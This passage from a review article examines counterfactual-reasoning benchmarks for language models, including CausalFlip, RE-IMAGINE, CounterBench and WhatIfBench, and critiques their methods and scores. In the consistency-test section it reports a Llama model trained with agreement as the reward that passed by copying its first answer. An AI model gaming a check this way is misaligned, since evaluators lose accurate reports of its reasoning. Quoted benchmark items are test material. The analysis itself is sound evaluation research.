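2. Write two similar questions about these events with opposite answers. Do higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season? (No.) Does the monsoon season increase both umbrella sales and traffic jams? (Yes.)
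3. Find three other events for which the same wordings have the opposite answers. Typing practice does increase typing speed during a city's budget week, and budget week increases neither. This prevents a model from learning that one wording always goes with "no".
4. Put one question from each pair in the training set and the other in the test set. A model that has learned to associate umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon with "no" will then give the wrong answer in the test.

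The monsoon example has a structure called a confounder, in which one event causes the other two. Other items use chains, in which one event causes a second and the second causes a third, or colliders, in which two events each cause the third. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, in three ways and tested each version on 1,000 questions per structure. One version learned from answers alone, and another from answers preceded by written reasoning. For the third, they gradually stopped training the model to reproduce the reasoning, starting with its earliest words, so that it might learn to reason without writing out the steps.

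They also repeated the training for the two versions with reasoning, this time inserting the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning in every training example. The table gives test accuracy, with the figures for the repeated training in brackets.

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Answers and written reasoning | 89.2% (69.9%) | 69.0% (54.7%) | 85.6% (71.0%) |
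| Reasoning gradually removed | 90.0% (76.9%) | 75.7% (69.2%) | 84.9% (76.8%) |

After answer-only training, the model scored 52–66%, hardly different from before, which suggests that it learned very little from the answers. Wang and colleagues instead take these poor results as a sign that the model relied on matching words, but the scores don't quite fit that explanation. A model that consistently gave each test question its training partner's answer would score close to zero, because that answer is always wrong.

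The large gains from written reasoning are also hard to interpret. For the confounder questions, the reasoning in the training examples includes facts about causal structure, such as that no causal path leads from one event to another. The test questions are about the same three events, so the model could have memorised this structure in training and recalled it in the test. Distinguishing recall from reasoning would require test questions about events that are not in the training set.

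The irrelevant passage reduced accuracy by an average of 16.1 percentage points after training on written reasoning, but by 9.2 when the reasoning was gradually removed during training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the second method makes a model less dependent on wording. But that method stops training on the earliest words first, and those words are the irrelevant passage. Accuracy may have fallen less simply because the model had less training in writing the passage. *CausalFlip*'s pairs are a good design, but these results come from a very small model and are weak evidence of what current systems would do.

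### Using code to fix the right answer

Pairs like these take work to write, and somebody has to decide the right answers. If a scenario exists as a computer program, the tester can change the program and run it to get the new answer. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) does this for existing benchmarks, including GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. It takes a Python program that solves a problem, changes the program, and has a language model describe the change in words. The model then translates the new problem back into code. *RE-IMAGINE* keeps the problem only if that code gives the same answer as the changed program.

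In one problem, some eggs go into breakfast, some go into muffins, and the rest are for sale. The program can change the numbers, add an irrelevant fact, make an existing quantity depend on a new one, or insert a condition that sets a quantity to zero. It can also leave the original text unchanged and add a supposition at the end that overrides one of the numbers, such as how many eggs go into the muffins.

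Most of the models Xu and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and o1, solved about 95% of the original problems. Nearly all lost around 10 percentage points when only the numbers changed, even though the steps to the solution were the same. This suggests they partly remembered the published problems. A manual check found mistakes in only about 3% of the problems with new numbers, so faulty problems can't account for the whole drop. Problems changed by adding a condition, a dependence or a supposition were harder still. Models did worse on changed problems with three steps than on original problems with seven, so extra length alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

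However, the egg problem states every quantity, so even the version with a supposition requires reasoning only about an intervention. *Executable Counterfactuals* adds a hidden value that the model has to infer. In one problem, Ravi orders catering trays at 68 dollars each, less a 14% discount, plus an unknown service fee per tray. Six trays cost 353.88 dollars, and the model has to work out how much 11 would have cost.

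```
6 trays after the discount:   6 × 68 × 0.86  = 350.88
fee per tray:                 (353.88 − 350.88) / 6 = 0.50
11 trays with the fee:        11 × 68 × 0.86 + 11 × 0.50 = 648.78
```

Like the inflow in the basement, the fee is hidden, so the model has to recover it by abduction before it can answer. Each problem has a twin that differs only in stating the fee. The twin requires no abduction, so comparing the two shows how much difficulty the hidden value adds.

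GPT-4o solved 93.1% of the twins but only 68.6% of the problems with a hidden value. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B solved 95.1% of the twins and 82.2% of the hidden-value problems. Part of the gap may come from arithmetic, since finding the fee takes extra steps, but the model has to take those steps to answer a counterfactual question.

The benchmark also includes such questions about short Python functions. One function adds a hidden number r to the input x if x is above 15 and r is below 5. It multiplies them if x is above 15 and r is 5 or more, and otherwise it subtracts x from r. If an input of 20 produced 23, r must have been 3, because multiplying would have given at least 100. An input of 10 would therefore have produced −7. In some functions, several hidden values fit the observed output, and the model has to list every answer they allow. OpenAI's o4-mini gave exactly the right set for 74.4%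 of functions with "while" loops, but only 42.3% of functions with three hidden numbers.

Vashishtha and colleagues also found that some models assumed an arbitrary value, such as r = 3, because finding the real one seemed too complicated. This is the same mistake as imagining an arbitrary storm in the basement example. The researchers count trying every possible value as a failure too, which seems harsh. It may be slow, but a model that tries them all and keeps those that fit the observation has done abduction.

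A test should include programs built differently from any the model has practised on. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, on a stronger model's solutions for functions with simple if/else conditions. The share of exactly right answers rose from 13.9% to 59.0% on new functions of this kind but fell from 3.3% to 2.1% on "while" loops. Training the model instead by rewarding correct final answers raised the scores to 67.8% and 8.1%. Both versions still failed on most "while" loops, so their high scores on the familiar functions didn't mean that either had a general method it could carry out.

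### Changing the case and changing it back

Double counterfactual consistency, a method from *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tests a model without an answer key. The model answers a question, changes the question and answers the new version, then undoes the change and answers again. It passes if its first and third answers agree.

In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. Microsoft's Phi-4 correctly calculated that 25 were OLED. It then supposed that a promotion had raised smart TV sales by five while total sales stayed at 40, which left 20 OLED sets. Finally, it removed the promotion and got 25 again, so it passed.

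In another example, Phi-4 worked out that a tube held 14 bouncy balls, given a total of 62 toys. It then changed the total to 70 and got 22. Both answers were right. Next, it should only have restored the total to 62, but it also invented a mistake in the count of stuffed animals and got 16, so it failed the test. A model may therefore fail only because it is bad at writing a question that undoes a change.

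Passing is even weaker evidence, because undoing the change brings back the original question, so a model can pass with either account of the flood. With the correct account, it answers 1,200 litres at first, 0 with a battery, and 1,200 again with the battery removed. If it instead attributes the flood to the storm overwhelming the pump, it answers 1,200 all three times. The method doesn't check the middle answer, which is the only one that differs.

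Lin and colleagues see it as an advantage that a model can pass with a wrong answer, because this separates causal reasoning from accuracy. They also argue that the third answer depends on the second being correct. But the model can get the third answer by solving the restored question from scratch, as Phi-4 did when it recalculated the television sales. A model that makes the same mistake every time will also pass.

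A model can also pass by copying its first answer. Lin and colleagues found an example after training Llama 3.2 3B with agreement as the reward. In the problem, 55-year-old Randolph would reveal his age only if he was at least 63 years older than Sydney. Otherwise the answer was to be 0. Randolph was only five years older, but the model wrongly treated 55 as at least 63 and answered 55. Its third question failed to undo the change. Although its reasoning on that question mentioned that the new rule called for a random number, the model answered 55 again and passed by matching its first answer.

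The researchers deliberately let this training run longer than usual, and they recommend stopping earlier. They also suggest asking the three questions separately, so that the model can't see its first answer when it gives the third. This would prevent the model from copying its first answer, but it could still make the same mistake again.

The method can still improve answers. Lin and colleagues had small models try again until their first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This generally improved accuracy on *RE-IMAGINE*'s changed mathematics problems but made little difference on the original ones. On changed programming problems, it helped the Llama models but made others worse. A tester who wanted to use the method as evidence about mechanisms would also have to check the middle answer, which requires the answer key that Lin and colleagues wanted to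 do without.

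## How well do models answer counterfactual questions that have a known answer?

In 2023, the strongest available model failed at tasks it normally did well when a familiar rule was changed. By 2026, leading models correctly answered roughly four in five formal counterfactual questions and nine in ten questions that combine a false premise with general knowledge. Part of that improvement comes from how the models were prompted, and some of the remaining errors may be due to faulty questions.

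### Changed rules in 2023

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that models could already do and changed a rule in each. One was the base-9 addition mentioned earlier. Another used a version of the programming language Python that numbered list positions from one instead of zero. A model with a general method should do about as well under either rule.

A low score might only mean that the model had not understood the new rule, so the researchers added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer depends on the rule. For addition, they asked which number follows a given one (in base 9, 20 follows 18). The table shows the percentage of correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 when told to think step by step.

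| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check on the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out a program's output, with positions numbered from one | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Placing objects by compass direction, with the map turned upside down | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
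| Drawing conclusions from premises that defy common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

On the chess task, GPT-4 always gave the correct positions of the pieces, but it did little better than chance at judging whether an opening was legal, as half of them were. Familiarity seems to explain much of the pattern. On arithmetic, GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 and 60.2% in base 8, both of which programmers use, but 56.5% in base 11.

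When the prompt included 16 worked examples, accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues stress that this is still below the 99.9% in base 10. The improvement seems at least as informative as the remaining gap, because it means GPT-4 could usually add in base 9 but didn't do so without examples. Accuracy can therefore fall after a rule change because the model fails to apply a method it has. Changed-rule tasks like these also test flexibility more than counterfactual reasoning in Pearl's sense.

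### From near chance to about 80%

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is closer to Pearl's definition. It contains 1,200 yes/no questions about systems of five to nine events. A shortened version might state that A causes B, that A and B together cause C, and that C causes D, then ask whether D would occur without A. The answer is no, because C needs A. The events have invented names such as "Ziklo", so knowledge of the world doesn't help. Some questions change one event and others change two. Some add an observation, or an event that influences both the changed event and the outcome. Exactly half the answers are "yes".

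Most models scored near chance with a plain prompt in early 2025. GPT-4o scored 52.8% and DeepSeek-V3 51.9%, while GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest, at 68.0%.

Performance depended heavily on the prompt, though. When Chen and colleagues told models to write out the causal graph and reason through it in steps, GPT-4o reached 75.8% and DeepSeek-V3 74.2%. Three of the ten models gained more than 20 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that this prompt doesn't significantly improve performance. Their own longer procedure, in which the model checks its steps and backtracks, brought Gemini 1.5 Flash to 89.9%.

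Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, later ran six newer models on *CounterBench* for comparison with WhatIfBench, their own set of open-ended questions. They also used IfQA, a 2023 benchmark whose questions start from a false premise and require general knowledge. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to accept the premise about Paris but still use its knowledge that the tower is in Paris. For IfQA, the table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

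| Model | CounterBench | IfQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6 | 92.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.0 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 76.7 | 93.0 |

These *CounterBench* scores are far higher than GPT-4o's 52.8%, but only 1 to 10 points higher than the 75.8% it reached when told to work through the graph. None of the six models matched Gemini 1.5 Flash with the longer procedure. Many newer models reason at length before answering, even when not told to. This probably accounts for much of the rise, since the early failures came largely from answering without working through the problem.

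The comparison is also rough. Several of the 2026 scores don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 1,200, so the rerun presumably left out some questions or replies. Both benchmarks are public, so models may have seen the questions in training, even those with invented names. Because *CounterBench* states the whole causal graph, it mostly tests whether a model can follow a change through known links. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores are best read as a minimum for what current systems can do.

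### When a premise contradicts what the model knows

Yamin and colleagues found that models did much worse on questions that look simpler. They gave a model a single causal premise, which could be one of four kinds, and asked whether one event causes another. The table shows results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 without extra training. A random guess would be right half the time.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
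|---|---|---|
| Repeats known facts | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds a new fact | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts known facts | Excessive rain makes deserts expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | About 50% |
| Irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

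The researchers think models fall back on stored knowledge when a premise contradicts it, perhaps because developers train them to be factually accurate. Training GPT-4o further on 160 counterfactual examples raised its accuracy to about 90% when the premise added a fact, but hardly helped when the premise contradicted one.

To remove the influence of accuracy training, the researchers trained small models from scratch on a network of invented facts. After further training on counterfactual questions, the models made the opposite error and repeated whatever the premise named. This gives the right answer, Italy, to the question about Paris, but it also gives "Canada" when the question is where the Eiffel Tower would be if New York were in Canada. The models had trouble learning when a premise mattered. When the researchers mixed counterfactual questions into the training from the start, accuracy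 approached 100% on every type of question, so the difficulty seems to come from how models are usually trained rather than from a limit on what they can learn.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored near chance on this test, but some of the 50% of answers marked wrong may be reasonable responses to unclear questions. For example, even if excessive rain did make deserts expand, it might not promote cactus growth, because the cacti could rot. A language model also generated the chains of events behind the questions, and the direct prompt included the instruction "Feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context", which could lead models to use the knowledge they are supposed to set aside. Models do sometimes revert to stored knowledge, but IfQA's premises are false too, and the six newer models answered about nine in ten of its questions correctly.

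### Which step fails

A final score doesn't show where a model went wrong. In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split counterfactual reasoning into four tasks: finding the variables, drawing the causal graph, identifying what the question changes, and inferring the outcome. They adapted 11 datasets of text, images, mathematics and code. For each task, they gave the model the correct results of the earlier tasks so that mistakes could not carry over.

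The running example is a student from a low-income family who has no tutoring, studies five hours a week and scores 78 on an exam. The question is what the score would have been with tutoring. Study time is the mediator, a step through which the cause affects the outcome.

Models drew the graph well, mostly scoring above 90 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong links. They were generally good at identifying the change. They had more trouble finding the mediator, because the text often doesn't state it. On CRASS, a set of short what-if questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.6 for the cause but 74.1 for the mediator.

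The models did worst at inferring what happens after the change. GPT-5 scored between 69.4 and 88.0 for the new outcome, depending on the dataset, and Meta's much smaller Llama 4 Scout scored between 39.2 and 63.5. Every model scored lower for the new outcome than for the new mediator on every dataset. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that 86% of the errors in replies to their step-by-step prompt on *CounterBench* occurred in the inference, after the model had described the causal links correctly.

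Some of the low scores may reflect disagreement with the answer key. In one item, a person runs a marathon and collapses, and the expected mediator is dehydration. A model that answered overexertion was marked wrong on the grounds that the text doesn't directly support that answer, although the text doesn't mention dehydration either.

A more serious limitation is that the study's formula leaves out abduction. It calculates the new study time and score from tutoring and family background alone, so it gives 85 for the student in the example and would also give 85 for a student from the same background who had scored only 60 without tutoring. In the earlier example of Joe and his homework, the remainder specific to Joe carried over into the hypothetical case, but this formula has no such remainder. The study therefore shows that models have trouble tracing the effects of a change, but it doesn't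 measure how well they use what actually happened.

In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) suggest two reasons why following a change is hard even when the question states every mechanism. A larger system has more interactions to track, and a prose description has to be turned into something like a set of equations before anyone can calculate with it. They had language models write simulated causal systems with meaningless variable names, then trained models on questions about them. This improved answers to causal questions on medical material that had not been in the training. Their scoring is also useful for testing, because questions about interventions and counterfactuals require the model to predict every variable in the system, which is much harder to do by luck than answering a yes/no question about one event.

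### Forty published policy findings

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) took 40 published findings from economics and social science and asked four models what would have happened without the policy or event each one studied. Each model answered every question ten times with each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials. GPT-5.2 got 96.3% right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 74.7% and GPT-4.1 67.6%.

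The totals mix two kinds of question. Fourteen findings came with a hypothesis to accept or reject, and the correct answer to all fourteen was "no". Models scored 98.7% on them, but a program that always printed "no" would have scored 100%. For the other 26, models had to say whether something would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly. GPT-5.2 scored 94.3% on these "two-sided" questions and GPT-4.1 scored 51.7%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

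The main claim in He's paper is that telling a model to think step by step helps less when a finding is counter-intuitive. One such finding is that fining parents for late pickup from a daycare centre made them late more often. According to He, the model's first intuition steers the reasoning that follows, so the model writes out steps without much deliberation, which He calls "slow talking".

The two-sided results offer some support. Ordinary prompting gave about 70% accuracy on both obvious and counter-intuitive findings. Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 26.7 points on the obvious findings but by only 13.8 points on the counter-intuitive ones. The published averages imply that accuracy reached at least 96% on the obvious findings, compared with 83.8% on the counter-intuitive ones.

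But only eight of the two-sided findings are counter-intuitive, and models did far worse on two of them, the daycare fines and a study of laws on carrying concealed handguns. Over all prompts, models got those two right 39% and 38% of the time but averaged 79% on the other six, higher than the 68.2% for obvious findings. The average for all eight was 69%, about the same as for obvious findings. If step-by-step prompting didn't change accuracy on the two hard questions, accuracy on the other six must have reached about 99%, and the apparent weakness on counter-intuitive findings would be due to two questions.

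He's statistical model shows a much stronger interaction, but it has another problem because it includes the fourteen yes/no questions, thirteen of which are counter-intuitive and none obvious. Models already got nearly all of these right, so a better prompt could hardly improve their scores. He notices that this imbalance distorts the result for another prompt, but doesn't apply the same caution to step-by-step prompting.

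It isn't clear which findings are counter-intuitive, because people disagree about what to expect. After sorting the findings, he had three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine predict the results. Each got about 64% right. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a level researchers conventionally call "fair".

The wording of the questions may explain some of the errors better than intuition does. For instance, releases of violent films reduced violent crime, so the correct answer about violent crime without those releases is "increase". A model could recall the finding correctly and still fail to reverse its direction. That would explain why models with an ordinary prompt failed on nearly a third of the obvious findings, the oddest result in the study, and why working step by step helped so much with them.

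He argues that the models knew the findings but failed to reason with them, because the number of times a study had been cited made no detectable difference to accuracy. Forty cases are too few to rule out such a difference, and citations are only a rough guide to what a model has learned. Asking the models what each study found would have shown whether they knew the findings. The test shows a large gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1, but gives little reason to think that counter-intuitive findings are especially hard for models. GPT-5.2 scored 94.5% on the two-sided questions about counter-intuitive findings, about the same as on the two-sided questions as a whole.

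### What a fall in accuracy shows

A sound method should give the same result when a problem is varied without changing its mechanism or answer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested this with 38 models on 60 graduate-level economics problems. A second version of each problem included a passage, typically about 37 words long, that looked relevant but had no bearing on the solution. The models answered every version five times, with and without a request for an explanation, which produced 45,402 graded responses.

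The models solved 58.7% of the original problems on average, and the best one solved 83.4%. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Accuracy fell by 11.4 points for models that reason by default and 13.9 points for models without a reasoning mode, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It fell even more, by 21 points, among answers that a fixed rule could grade, so the drop doesn't depend on the model that graded the rest.

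When the prompt requested an explanation, the share of responses whose reasoning matched the worked solution fell from 57.9% to 45.9%. The share whose answer followed from their own reasoning hardly changed (85.9% and 84.6%). Most of the additional wrong answers therefore followed from the reasoning given, and a reader who checked only for that consistency would have missed the problem.

The test doesn't fully separate recalling a familiar pattern from working out the answer through the mechanism, although Akimitsu presents it as a way to do so. A student who understands the economics can also be distracted, and a model that had memorised an answer might give it regardless of the added text. The design also has no version with a harmless passage of the same length, so we can't tell how much of the fall comes from misleading content and how much from adding any text at all. The result does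 show that something outside the mechanism affects these models' answers.

A drop in accuracy supports a stronger conclusion when the variation changes the right answer. If both versions are equally difficult and the model has understood the change, some of its original successes must have come from a method that doesn't carry over. But equal difficulty is hard to guarantee. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums have slightly more digits on average in base 9 than in base 10. They also acknowledge that a musician asked for a note of a melody in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

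A model's wrong answers can help show why it failed, but a test that records only right and wrong loses this information. For 27 plus 62 in base 9, a model that answers 89 has ignored the new rule, but one that answers 101 has probably tried to apply it and made a mistake. In the basement example, "1,200 litres" in reply to the battery question is the answer a model would give if it assumed the storm had overwhelmed the pump. An answer of 37 litres fits neither account and looks more like an arithmetic error.

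Average accuracy can also hide failures when it doesn't fall, which is another reason to score related answers together. A model that gets 80 of 100 scenarios right before they are changed and 80 right afterward may have gotten as few as 60 right both times.

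## How is a causal explanation graded when no single outcome is correct?

The tests so far had an answer key, but many what-if questions don't. Asked what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted, one person might say the mobile internet would have grown more slowly, while another might say some other pocket device would have taken over. Both answers are defensible, so a judge has to grade the explanation instead of the outcome.

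In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang and colleagues introduced WhatIfBench, a benchmark of 220 questions like this. They collected 611 candidates from sites such as Quora, AlternateHistory and xkcd's What If, and kept 36%, more than half of them after revision. The final set has 113 questions about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 that combine the two. Models answer in ordinary prose. A grading system called PRISM then gives each answer a process score for its causal links and a rubric score for how well it meets criteria written for that question. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 does all of the grading.

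### Turning an answer into links and marks

GPT-5.4 first splits the answer into short claims and labels the relations between them. Relations labelled as cause, condition, result or consequence count as causal links, but background, contrast and order in time do not. GPT-5.4 then checks, one link at a time, whether the answer explicitly supports it. Its instructions are to answer no by default and to reject any link that a reader would have to fill in from outside knowledge.

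For the rubric score, it marks each criterion from 1 to 10. The scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, are:

```
process score = 100 × supported causal links / all causal links found
                (0 if the answer has no causal links)
rubric score  = 100 × sum of the marks / (10 × number of criteria)
final score   = (process score + rubric score) / 2
```

Here is an invented answer to the smartphone question: "Smartphones never caught on, so people kept carrying separate cameras. Without smartphones, ride-hailing companies could not match passengers with nearby drivers, and as a result taxi firms kept most of their customers. City centres had less traffic."

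GPT-5.4 might find four causal links here. The lack of smartphones leads to separate cameras and to the failure of ride-hailing, that failure helps the taxi firms, and the taxi firms' success reduces traffic. The answer states the first three links, but it mentions the reduced traffic after the taxi firms without saying that one caused the other. The process score is therefore 3/4, or 75. Suppose the rubric has four criteria and the answer gets 8 for keeping to the premise, 5 for explaining mechanisms, 4 for following the consequences over decades and 3 for handling uncertainty. That totals 20 out of 40, a rubric score of 50. Averaging the two scores gives a final score of 62.5.

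A low process score can result from a gap in the explanation or from inconsistent readings of the text in the two grading steps. The instructions for finding links forbid adding causal steps that the answer doesn't state. If GPT-5.4 had followed them strictly, it would have left out the link to traffic, and the same answer would have scored 100. Omissions don't lower the score, so an answer that clearly states one link and no others would also score 100.

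### What the models scored

| Model | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

These same six models answered about nine in ten of IfQA's closed questions correctly. All of them did better on science and technology than on history and society. GPT-5.5's process scores, for example, were 72.77 and 57.38.

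Wang and colleagues take the results to mean that fluent stories often hide fragile causal reasoning. Their worked example suggests another reason for low scores. The question is what would have happened if the United States had used female combat pilots in the Second World War. The answer discusses pilot shortages, resistance in Congress and the army, and the later campaign for women's rights. It received marks of 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5, for a rubric score of 50.

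The answer got the 3 because it didn't describe an earlier historical change that would have made the policy possible. It also lost marks for not mentioning the Soviet Union's female pilots. But the question didn't ask how the policy came about or how other countries compared. The model never saw the rubric and was told to answer directly. On Lewis's view, an explanation isn't wrong because it chooses other parts of the causal history. So part of the rubric score measures whether the model guessed which topics the rubric covers.

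The researchers also sorted the weak answers, those with a final score below 60, by type of failure. An answer could have more than one type. The table gives the percentage of each model's weak answers that had each type.

| Failure | What goes wrong | GPT-5.5 | Other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise drift | The answer departs from the supposition, for instance by letting people look up directions on their smartphones | 14.5 | 30.3–38.8 |
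| Causal gap | A causal link lacks support or an intermediate step | 49.3 | 59.9–70.3 |
| Topology fragmentation | A long chain of consequences breaks into separate pieces | 42.0 | 37.0–55.3 |
| Mechanism missing | The answer gives too little detail about how a change comes about | 18.8 | 29.7–57.2 |
| Rubric misalignment | The answer fails the criteria for that question | 15.9 | 27.5–54.5 |

These rates are shares of each model's weak answers, so they understate the differences between models, because weaker models also had more weak answers. The percentages are consistent with 69 weak answers out of 220 for GPT-5.5 and 158 out of 220 for GLM-5.1. If those counts are right, premise drift affected about 5% of all of GPT-5.5's answers and 28% of GLM-5.1's. The labels come from PRISM's scores and the judge's comments, so any grading mistakes affect them too. Causal gaps may be the most common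 failure partly because so many links fail the process score.

### Agreement and robustness

PRISM's final scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human scores, compared with 0.94 between human scorers. They differed from the human scores by 5.9 points on average, while the human scorers differed from one another by 3.7. This is fairly good agreement for a single answer, and random errors should mostly cancel out when averaged over 220 answers.

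The process scores are harder to reconcile with a separate audit, in which people checked the links that GPT-5.4 had found and considered 93–95% of the causal relations valid. In the main results, GPT-5.4 rejected between a third and nearly half of the links. It may have been stricter than the people in the audit. Another possible reason is how the program builds the graph. When GPT-5.4 connects one group of claims to another, the program draws a link from every claim in the first group to every claim in the second. Three claims that together explain two results can become six links, some of which are not in the answer.

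Three other checks supported the grading method. Answers that only restated the question got a final score of 6.04, close to the minimum of 5. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers, its score stayed within a point of the original 64.62, and the short answers did best. Regrading everything with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 left the models in the same order and changed no final score by more than 1.57 points, so GPT-5.5's first place doesn't depend on using a grader from its own company.

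However, an overall score can stay stable while scores on individual subjects change a lot. A prompt that told GPT-5.5 to reason through the causal structure barely changed its overall process score, which was 66.12, but the score fell by about 9 points on science and technology and rose by about 11 on history and society. The prompt seems unlikely to have made the model that much worse at scientific reasoning, so the score probably depends a good deal on how an answer sets out its causal links.

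### A coherent explanation that is false

Here is another invented answer to the smartphone question: "Because smartphones never caught on, nobody developed lithium-ion batteries, which no earlier device had used. Without these batteries, modern electric cars were impossible. Because there were no electric cars, demand for petrol was higher, which raised oil prices."

The answer gets a process score of 100 because all four of its links are explicit, while the more sensible answer about taxis gets 75. But the first link is false, because camcorders and laptops used lithium-ion batteries in the 1990s, long before smartphones were common. The other three links depend on that mistake.

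Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the process score measures coherence, textual support and consistency, and doesn't establish causal truth in the real world. This limit is unavoidable because, under the grading instructions, the judge considers only whether the text makes the connection. A model could improve its process score just by adding "because" and "as a result" to its answers.

The rubric offers some protection by instructing the judge to cap the average mark at 6 if an answer contains a major factual error. But an answer with an average mark of 6 and a process score of 100 still gets a final score of 80, about 15 points above GPT-5.5's average. My four-link story would score lower because it is short, but a longer story built on the same mistake might not.

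The judge is given only the question, the rubric and the answer, so whether it detects the mistake depends on its background knowledge. If the rubric had a criterion about the mobile internet, the battery story would lose marks for omitting it, but the false claim could still go undetected. An explanation of the flooded basement could also state every link and still wrongly say that the storm overwhelmed the pump. A rubric would reliably catch this error only if it included the power cut, so its writer would already have to know the mechanism.

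Judges may also fail to apply the criteria they are given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 medical conversations in which a small model, Mistral 7B, reversed the grading criteria while the responses stayed the same. The judge's verdict reversed for only 16.8% of responses by the model Gemma and 32.2% of those by Llama. The test is somewhat unfair, because a response that never mentions doctors fails both "advises seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". The result also may not hold for a judge as strong as GPT-5.4. Still, it is a reason to test a judge on deliberately false explanations before trusting its grades, especially since fluent writing can also sway judges.

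On WhatIfBench, a mark of 1 or 2 can mean either that the answer is wrong or that it has too little support. Grading errors separately from omissions partly solves this problem. The judge in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) can decide that an answer meets a requirement, partially meets it, omits it or contradicts it. If the rubric requires a particular plant species and the answer names one from another genus, the verdict is "contradicts". However, the judge can only give this verdict when the rubric includes a fact that the answer could contradict.

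An older method had the same weakness. In 2024, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, presented IBE-Eval, which scored explanations by features that philosophers associate with good ones. A model had to explain each of two possible answers to a causal question, and IBE-Eval chose the answer with the better explanation. It used four features:

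- **Consistency:** whether a logic program could derive the conclusion from the premise and the explanation's if-then steps.
- **Parsimony:** how few steps the derivation took and how few new concepts the explanation introduced.
- **Coherence:** how strongly the "if" part of each step supported the "then" part, according to a language model trained to judge this.
- **Uncertainty:** how much the explanation hedged, with more hedging counting against it.

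In one example, a balloon has expanded, and the question is whether somebody blew into it or pricked it. The model's explanation for pricking was that it lowers the pressure inside, so the air outside makes the balloon expand. The physics is backwards, but the steps connect, so this explanation passed the consistency test, as the correct one did, and scored worse only on the other features. Consistency alone picked the right answer 51–55% of the time, hardly better than chance, compared with 70–77% for all the features together and at least 90% for people.

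Hedging was the best single predictor, because the models hedged more in their explanations for wrong answers. It reflected the models' own uncertainty, so it would stop working with a model that argued for wrong answers without hedging. Dalal and colleagues note that false but consistent explanations can pass.

More recent tests often compare a free-form explanation with a reference explanation instead. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) does this for many of its 27 datasets. On one of these datasets, ART, Qwen 3.5 27B chose the better of two explanations 92% of the time, but the judge accepted only 53% of the explanations the model wrote. Writing an explanation is harder than choosing one, but some of the gap may also come from the judge rejecting good explanations that differed from the reference, a problem WhatIfBench tries to avoid.

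### Checking the explanation against the evidence

A judge can check whether the evidence supplied with a question supports the explanation, even if nobody knows the true cause. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited 14,922 explanations of unusual days in US college students' lives. Three small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5 nano) received three days of sensor data and, where available, mood reports. On the last day, the student had moved less, slept less or felt worse than was usual for them, and the model had to explain why.

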